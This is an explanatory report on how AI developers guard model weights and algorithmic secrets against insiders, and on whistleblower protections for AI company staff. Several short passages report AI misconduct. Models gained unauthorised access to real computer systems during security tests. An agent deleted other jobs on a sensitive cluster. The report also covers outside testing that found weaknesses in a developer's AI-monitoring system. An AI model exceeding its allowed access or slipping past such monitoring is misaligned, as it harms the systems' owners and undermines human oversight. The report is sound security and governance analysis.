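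Open models have since become much stronger, and NVIDIA describes Qwen3.8 as near the frontier. Leaking a model no better than Qwen3.8 would add little danger, but researchers would also learn little they couldn't learn from a model they can already download. Both the danger and the possible benefit are larger for a model well ahead of the open ones.

Model weights are usually poor evidence of wrongdoing. They don't show what managers knew about a risk, while an internal test report might do so in a few pages, just as the short Verizon order revealed the phone-records programme. If the dispute is about how the model behaves, outsiders may need to test it, but supervised access would often be enough. Journalists could hold back most of Snowden's files, but someone who leaks weights can't easily limit the harm, because nobody knows how to remove the dangerous parts of a model and be sure they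 are gone.

### Algorithmic secrets

AI companies also have secrets that are much more like documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

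Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in a conversation, so their size doesn't protect them. At RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour, a 50 KB design note could be copied out in less than eight minutes. One training technique can also be useful without the rest. Companies can't keep all these insights in one protected place, because they are spread across code, slides, messages and researchers' memories.

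A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen technique can improve every model its holder builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have had a working model, but could have made any language model they trained more useful. They would still have needed chips, data and engineers, and their advantage would have shrunk once others discovered it.

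The researchers list 44 attack vectors for insights. Several of the new ones require no computer skills, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing an expert into conversation. The researchers' main remedy is to apply the need-to-know rule by dividing insights into compartments and showing each one only to the people who need it. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

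Compartmentalizing research would cause much the same problem as restricting intelligence reports, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. Without compartments, though, an employee who could not get the weights past an egress limit could still photograph the slides explaining how to train the next model. The experts consulted mostly accepted that strong security was useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

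## How do AI developers limit staff access to weights?

AI developers use several controls that would have slowed Manning and Snowden, including caps on outgoing data and approval by a second person. But Anthropic, which has described its defences in unusual detail, does not claim they would stop an employee whose job involves the weights. Almost everything the public knows about these controls comes from the companies.

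### Which employees do the defences cover?

Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant for models that could give real help to someone making, for example, a biological weapon. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said the standard covers most attackers outside governments, such as criminals and corporate spies, along with "unsophisticated insiders", but not "sophisticated insiders".

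A footnote in the report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a researcher who knows nothing about computer security could count as one. The standard covers only insiders who have no access to those systems and no right to request it. Manning and Snowden both had routine access to the networks they copied from, so an employee in a similar position would fall outside what Anthropic claims to defend against.

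Until May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The change to the present, broader exclusion matters a good deal here because the old wording seemed to promise protection against an employee acting alone. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. The company put the standard into effect in the same month as the change.

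Employees outside the standard's scope face the same controls as everyone else, and some of those controls might stop them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would. Its August 2026 Risk Report kept this exclusion, according to a security blog's review of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable government hackers. It is well placed to judge its own defences but knows much less about its competitors'.

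OpenAI's position is less clear. In 2025 an industry critic argued in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company should name the attackers it planned to withstand and those it did not, as Anthropic does, and should make the weights very hard to download, even for staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section on managing security risks. That August, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its commitments on insiders may change as a result.

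Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels as targets. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 3, the lowest level that covers insiders, for models that could greatly speed up AI research. This recommendation doesn't show which controls the company has in place.

### Access and approval

A training cluster is a large group of linked computers that trains a model. Its software reads and writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, all day, so the controls have to let automated jobs handle the weights while preventing people from taking them.

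Someone with standing access can open the weights at any time without asking. Under temporary access, a researcher gives a reason, receives the narrowest permission the work requires and loses it when the session ends. If a researcher needs the weights for four hours a month, their account can open them for 48 hours a year instead of 8,760, or about 0.5 per cent of the time. This protects well against an outsider who steals the researcher's login, but less well against the researcher, who can wait for an approved session.

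In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to grant only temporary access to weights, and to build research tools that don't expose them directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The NSA once declared a similar reduction complete without having reduced anything, so it would help to have figures, which Anthropic did not give.

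Limiting access to weights mostly hinders people who study a model's inner workings, since they commonly have full read access. A tool that returns only certain measurements can't support an experiment its designers didn't foresee, so researchers with a new method may have to wait for engineers to extend the tool.

Anthropic uses two-person approval, which requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Its 2024 plan also called for a written justification and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is making the request. People cannot approve every file that an automated job opens, so the plan also required code review, in which a second person checks changes to the programs that handle weights. This makes it harder to hide a copying step in a program that already has permission.

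Requiring approval for access to the weights is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval to copy them, because a colleague might reasonably let someone open the weights to fix a failed training run and never learn that a copy went elsewhere. RAND's level 3 calls for several people to approve a full copy. Anthropic redacted a note attached to its description of two-person approval, citing public safety, so outsiders may be missing an important qualification.

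A researcher who makes one request a day and waits 20 minutes for approval would spend about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week waiting. Frequent requests also make approvers careless. Anthropic saw this among staff who approve commands written by its coding assistant. Their review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. Most users had set the assistant to run simple commands without asking. Two-person approval will probably work better if requests are rare, which is another reason to give fewer people access.

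### Egress limits and alerts

When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls and singled out its egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems, as the one most specific to protecting weights. The company has described these limits only in general terms, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

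In 2026 Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Other controls stop staff from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which would otherwise be an easy way around a network cap. OpenAI uses "stricter access and egress controls", according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, which does not explain how they work.

Blocking traffic by default is inconvenient for researchers, who often download software and data from outside and share results with partners. Each new destination needs an exception, and the developer has to keep internal copies of the software its researchers use most. Developers also move checkpoints between their own data centres. These transfers are as large as a theft of the weights would be, so their exceptions have to specify both the source and the destination.

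The amount of data read is a poor basis for alerts inside a cluster, as it was on the NSA's network. Reading a terabyte of weights is normal for a training job and for many researchers. It is better to base alerts on whether an action fits the person's role and current project, and on where the file is going. Someone who tests finished models has a reason to load one, but not to copy old checkpoints into personal storage.

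Even a good alarm system creates work. If staff and automated jobs opened weights 3,000 times a day and the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of these events, investigators would receive 30 false alerts a day. At half an hour each, these would take 15 hours to investigate. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be three false alerts, taking an hour and a half. False alerts also take up researchers' time, because they have to explain unusual work, and their job often involves trying something new.

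Decoys avoid much of this difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic planned to place fake model weights on its systems and watch for anyone who opened them. Few people would have a good reason to open a decoy, so an alert would be worth investigating whatever the person's role.

An alert about weights also has to pause the transfer automatically, before anyone investigates, because without an egress limit a trillion-parameter model could be copied out over a fast connection in about two hours. By comparison, organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, according to a 2026 Ponemon Institute study cited in Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies' security chiefs.

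Anthropic says that it collects its logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies, but an incident in 2026 gives some reason to doubt how quickly it notices problems. During security tests, its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, Anthropic itself said that the earliest case went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The tests took place on another company's systems and nobody took any weights, but the records had been available all along, as the logs of Manning's searches had been.

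### Administrators, job changes and contractors

Cluster administrators, like those at the NSA, may be able to bypass access rules or turn off logging. Under independent oversight, logs go immediately to a system the administrators can't edit, and people outside their team investigate the alerts. Anthropic's 2024 plan had the security team review infrastructure changes, and the company now also reviews changes to infrastructure code automatically.

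Reviewing changes in advance is difficult during an emergency. If a cluster fails at 3 a.m., waiting for a reviewer could waste hours of computing time on an expensive training run. A sensible compromise is to let an administrator in immediately, alert another team at the same time, and require an explanation the next day.

Oversight also has to cover a company's leaders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, every developer should prevent malicious employees, even those with the highest level of access, from using its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would restrict contractors and employees "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

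Removing access when someone changes jobs is cheaper than most of these measures. A company can link permissions to its staff records, so that a transfer cancels the employee's old permissions the same day. Snowden could still use his old workstation after he moved to Booz Allen Hamilton. None of the ten controls in Anthropic's February report deals specifically with job changes, but one would help. It requires users of privileged cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour, so a session opened before a transfer should soon end if somebody has cancelled the permission. Researchers who move teams often keep helping their old colleagues for a few weeks, and would need temporary access.

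Under equal rules, contractors would face the same vetting, logging and approvals as employees with the same access. Anthropic already lets only approved devices managed by the company connect to systems containing weights. To meet this rule, a contractor would need a company laptop, which costs money and delays the start of work. Developers also rent computers from cloud companies, whose staff maintain the machines. The August review notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers of computing power have more mature security than others.

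Contractors have already misused access at Anthropic, though not to weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had access to one of the company's most capable models for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, as the Army did with Manning, and closed off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. Only the vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people doing this kind of work, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

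### What outsiders have checked

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of whether an employee could copy the weights at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The absence of a known theft by an employee is only weak evidence that the controls work, since few people may have tried and a company might not notice a successful copy.

The closest outside assessments examined risks from AI systems rather than from staff. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This is evidence that outside testing finds problems insiders miss, but it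 is little help in judging how well Anthropic guards against a human thief.

In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten controls it listed, without identifying which six. A precise list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but the redactions also leave outsiders unable to tell whether an exception is minor or defeats the control.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, but neither fully closes this gap. A reviewer must examine any Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, can request a review in other cases. The reviewer would see nearly all the redacted text and publish an opinion on the reasoning. About once a year, a third party will also check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.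 The NSA's auditors visited sites and found unlocked server racks, which a review of documents could have missed.

### AI agents with staff access

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision, increasingly hold permissions like those of staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, urges the US government to treat such agents as a possible insider risk. It cites Manning and Snowden as insiders with authorised access, and notes that most insider-threat rules refer to a person and so may not cover software. It recommends testing each agent for its particular job, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that limit the harm if it still misbehaves. It goes too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, because a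 developer can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, though a flaw that the tests miss may then affect every copy. The memorandum accepts that misbehaviour in experiments doesn't prove that agents will behave the same way at work. But developers don't always monitor the agents they use. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted many other jobs. People noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. OpenAI says it monitors all agentic use of its model Astra, including during training.

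### Should the law require it?

A developer that pays for strong security may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures in general, saying that if only careful companies slow down, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Rules that apply to everyone would reduce this disadvantage.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reviews seven existing US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It sketches three ways to enforce standards on AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on cooperation.

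| Approach | Who has to comply | How outsiders check | Strongest penalty | RAND's security rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | All high-risk developers | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | Suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Audits by a third party, vulnerability scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
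| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Audits by a third party, vulnerability scans | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No required checks | None | Low |

The first approach would need a new act of Congress and would place the heaviest burden on industry. Under federal authorisation, the government could use its buying power without new legislation, but a company could avoid the rules by giving up government work. Developers would accept certification more easily because they would help write the standards, though their involvement might make the standards weaker. In the cooperative approach, the government could share intelligence and give companies access to its personnel vetting programmes. Vetting might catch an employee who lied about a previous job, but it would struggle to predict leaks, as it does in the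 intelligence agencies.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about proposals, based on case studies and interviews. Still, legal standards seem the best suited to insider theft, because they provide for inspections and protect whistleblowers. Some tests should begin with an ordinary researcher's account and permissions, since a tester who tries to break in from the internet learns little about insiders.

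The laws in force in 2026 are much less strict than this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. Developers choose their own controls, but the Act can penalise them for not following what they publish. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice under the Act lists insiders among the threats companies should plan for. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules.

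California's approach at least gives developers a legal reason to keep their promises. It may not help much if a developer promises little, since a company could publish an account that openly excludes employees with access to the weights.

### Objections

Many researchers worry most that access limits will delay their work. During its 2026 security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Protecting weights alone would take less effort, because the drive also covered other risks, but these figures leave out the time researchers lose each day to approvals and blocked connections. Nobody has published a good measurement of that loss, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about it. The burden is probably acceptable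 while few people need the weights themselves, but it would be much greater if a company applied the same rules to everything its researchers share.

Monitoring can also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. AI can read nearly all of these logs cheaply. A manager could use the same logs to find out which employees had discussed a safety problem with colleagues or looked up the company's complaints procedure. Because leakers are rare, almost everyone the system flags will be innocent. A company can log who opens the weights, which is easy to justify, without searching employees' messages for signs of disloyalty, which is much harder to justify. It can also keep the logs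 away from line managers and delete them after a fixed period.

Another objection is that need-to-know rules can conceal misconduct. If each employee sees only a small part of the work, nobody may see enough to recognise that a model is unsafe or that a public statement is false. Redactions cause the same problem for outsiders, who have to trust that the company is withholding weaknesses for security and not to avoid criticism. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance, so they can compare the public version with a fuller one. A company can also let staff read the results of its safety tests without giving them access to the weights.

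## Can AI company staff report concerns safely?

California law now lets employees of large AI developers report certain dangers to the state and sue if the company retaliates. But it leaves out contractors and many kinds of harm, and it doesn't require anyone who receives a report to stop a release. These gaps matter for security because someone who believes the company is hiding a danger, and sees no safe way to report it, has a motive to leak. Access controls limit what that person can copy but don't remove the motive.

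Staff can also report that model weights are badly guarded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's defences against theft by foreign agents. He said OpenAI had given him a warning over the memo and later fired him, giving leaking as the official reason. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

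### The complaints of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, he wrote to the company later that year about agreements that might illegally restrict its staff.

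In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

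The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and they asked for much less than a right to publish whatever an employee thought the public should see.

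### The laws and bills

The table compares the main protections as they stood in December 2026. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed | Covers reports about the AI Act from August 2026 |
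| Who is covered | Employees only | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others |
| Which concerns count | Violations of law; for some employees, catastrophic risks | Violations of federal law, poorly handled dangers, security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office |
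| After retaliation | Lawsuit, court order, fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Remedies set by each country |

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. If the danger breaks no law, only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting it, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

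The danger also has to come from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
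- escaping the control of its developer or user

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify under SB 53. New York law, by contrast, protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

An employee who sues under SB 53 only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. These rules protect employees more than the state's fine does, because the fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

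An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed their removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments also weakened safeguards critics had sought. Leaving out contractors is a serious gap because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, as LawAI notes.

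The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover contractors and would set no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. It would protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of any security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI, which LawAI reads as including model weights and algorithmic secrets.

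A whistleblower would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could go to a federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. No contract, including an exit agreement, could waive these rights.

Even supporters of the bill think its wording could cause some whistleblowers' claims to fail. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the requirement that the company failed to "appropriately respond", because an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the report was unprotected. Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to outside organisations that test models, and to people who go public after other ways of reporting a concern fail.

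Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). There is no sign that the AI protections have since become law.

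Congress could also weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that process to influence AI governance elsewhere.

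In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports about developers of general-purpose models.

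The directive covers relatives who could suffer at work because of a report, while SB 53 does not. LawAI considers this protection important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

### Companies' own policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, gives staff several internal contacts and an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

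These promises address some of the complaints made in 2024, but the company still investigates itself and can rewrite its policy. Contractors get only as much protection as the company chooses to offer. In California, a promise is more binding if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework, because breaking it can then bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

### An engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous

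Suppose an engineer at a large California AI developer maintains the servers that hold a model's weights. The engineer sees test results and concludes that the model would give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and the release breaks no law and complies with its safety framework.

It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect the engineer. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights that causes damage, so LawAI suggests that "covered employee" could be read broadly to include anyone responsible for information security. A narrow reading would include only members of the safety team. A court might settle the question, but only after the engineer had taken the risk of reporting.

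If the law does cover the engineer, these routes are open:

- The company's anonymous channel: the company must send the engineer monthly updates, and its officers and directors must see reports at least once a quarter. With the release three weeks away, both could come too late. The decision stays with the people who planned the release.
- The California Attorney General: the office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for it to intervene if nobody has broken the law.
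- A federal authority: SB 53 protects the report, but LawAI found that no federal body had established jurisdiction over such risks when the law was new.

The California Attorney General is willing to confront a large developer, and sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But that suit concerns allegedly unlawful conduct, and the engineer has no unlawful conduct to report.

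A federal power to block releases would help more. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would create this power and also override state AI laws. The engineer could then report concerns to someone able to stop the release, but might lose the state law that made reporting safer.

The engineer could also use the AI Office's online tool if the company offers the model in Europe. A release that is lawful in California may breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand changes or restrict the model on the European market. But the directive probably would not protect a job in California, so the engineer would have to rely on staying anonymous.

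Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the engineer for going to a journalist. SB 53 would not protect a contractor doing the same work for using any of these routes. The federal bill would protect both the engineer and the contractor if they told a regulator or a member of Congress, provided the company's response to the danger had been inadequate.

The kind of danger also matters. If the engineer feared that criminals would use the model to attack hospitals, that danger would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people might die, because humans would be directing the attacks.

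The federal bill would protect only lawful acts, so it would give no cover to an engineer who took the weights as proof.

### How much do staff use these routes?

There is little public evidence on whether AI company staff can report concerns safely. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised information each year on reports from covered employees. The employees' reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Even a full count would leave out people who stayed silent because they did not know whether the law covered them. Companies have to notify covered employees of their rights, so an anonymous staff survey could measure how many had received a notice and how many would trust the reporting channel.

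Some staff have spoken up. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer and named whistleblower protection among the measures that still deserved Congress's attention.

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages everyone still at the company from raising concerns. SB 53's rules on proof suit this kind of dispute, but concerns about child safety would probably not meet its definition of catastrophic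 risk.

A new right to complain may protect staff less than expected, judging by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. Gitau and colleagues recount that two of the lawmakers who wrote it, including Grassley, later objected to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company itself. The AI bill would also send complaints to the Department of Labor, and staff of outside testing organisations could lose for a similar reason.

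### The employers' case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep many concerns confidential. A thief may be able to use a complaint about weak security to get in, and a complaint about a training method may reveal the method. Test results on biological weapons could contain dangerous details. An employee may also not know all the relevant facts. The engineer in the example might not know that the company planned to add another safeguard before release.

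Frank internal criticism also depends partly on confidentiality. If researchers expect colleagues to publish every disagreement, they may stop writing down their doubts, which would leave managers and investigators with less evidence.

These arguments are much stronger against publishing a concern than against reporting it confidentially to a regulator. Under SB 53, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. The arguments also do not justify the exit agreements of 2024, because a lifelong ban on criticism covers opinions that reveal no secrets.

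Confidential reporting can leave an employee not knowing whether anyone has acted. SB 53 requires a large developer to update the employee every month on an internal report, but it doesn't require the Attorney General to do the same. An engineer who reports to the state and hears nothing may conclude that the office ignored the warning, even if investigators are working on it.
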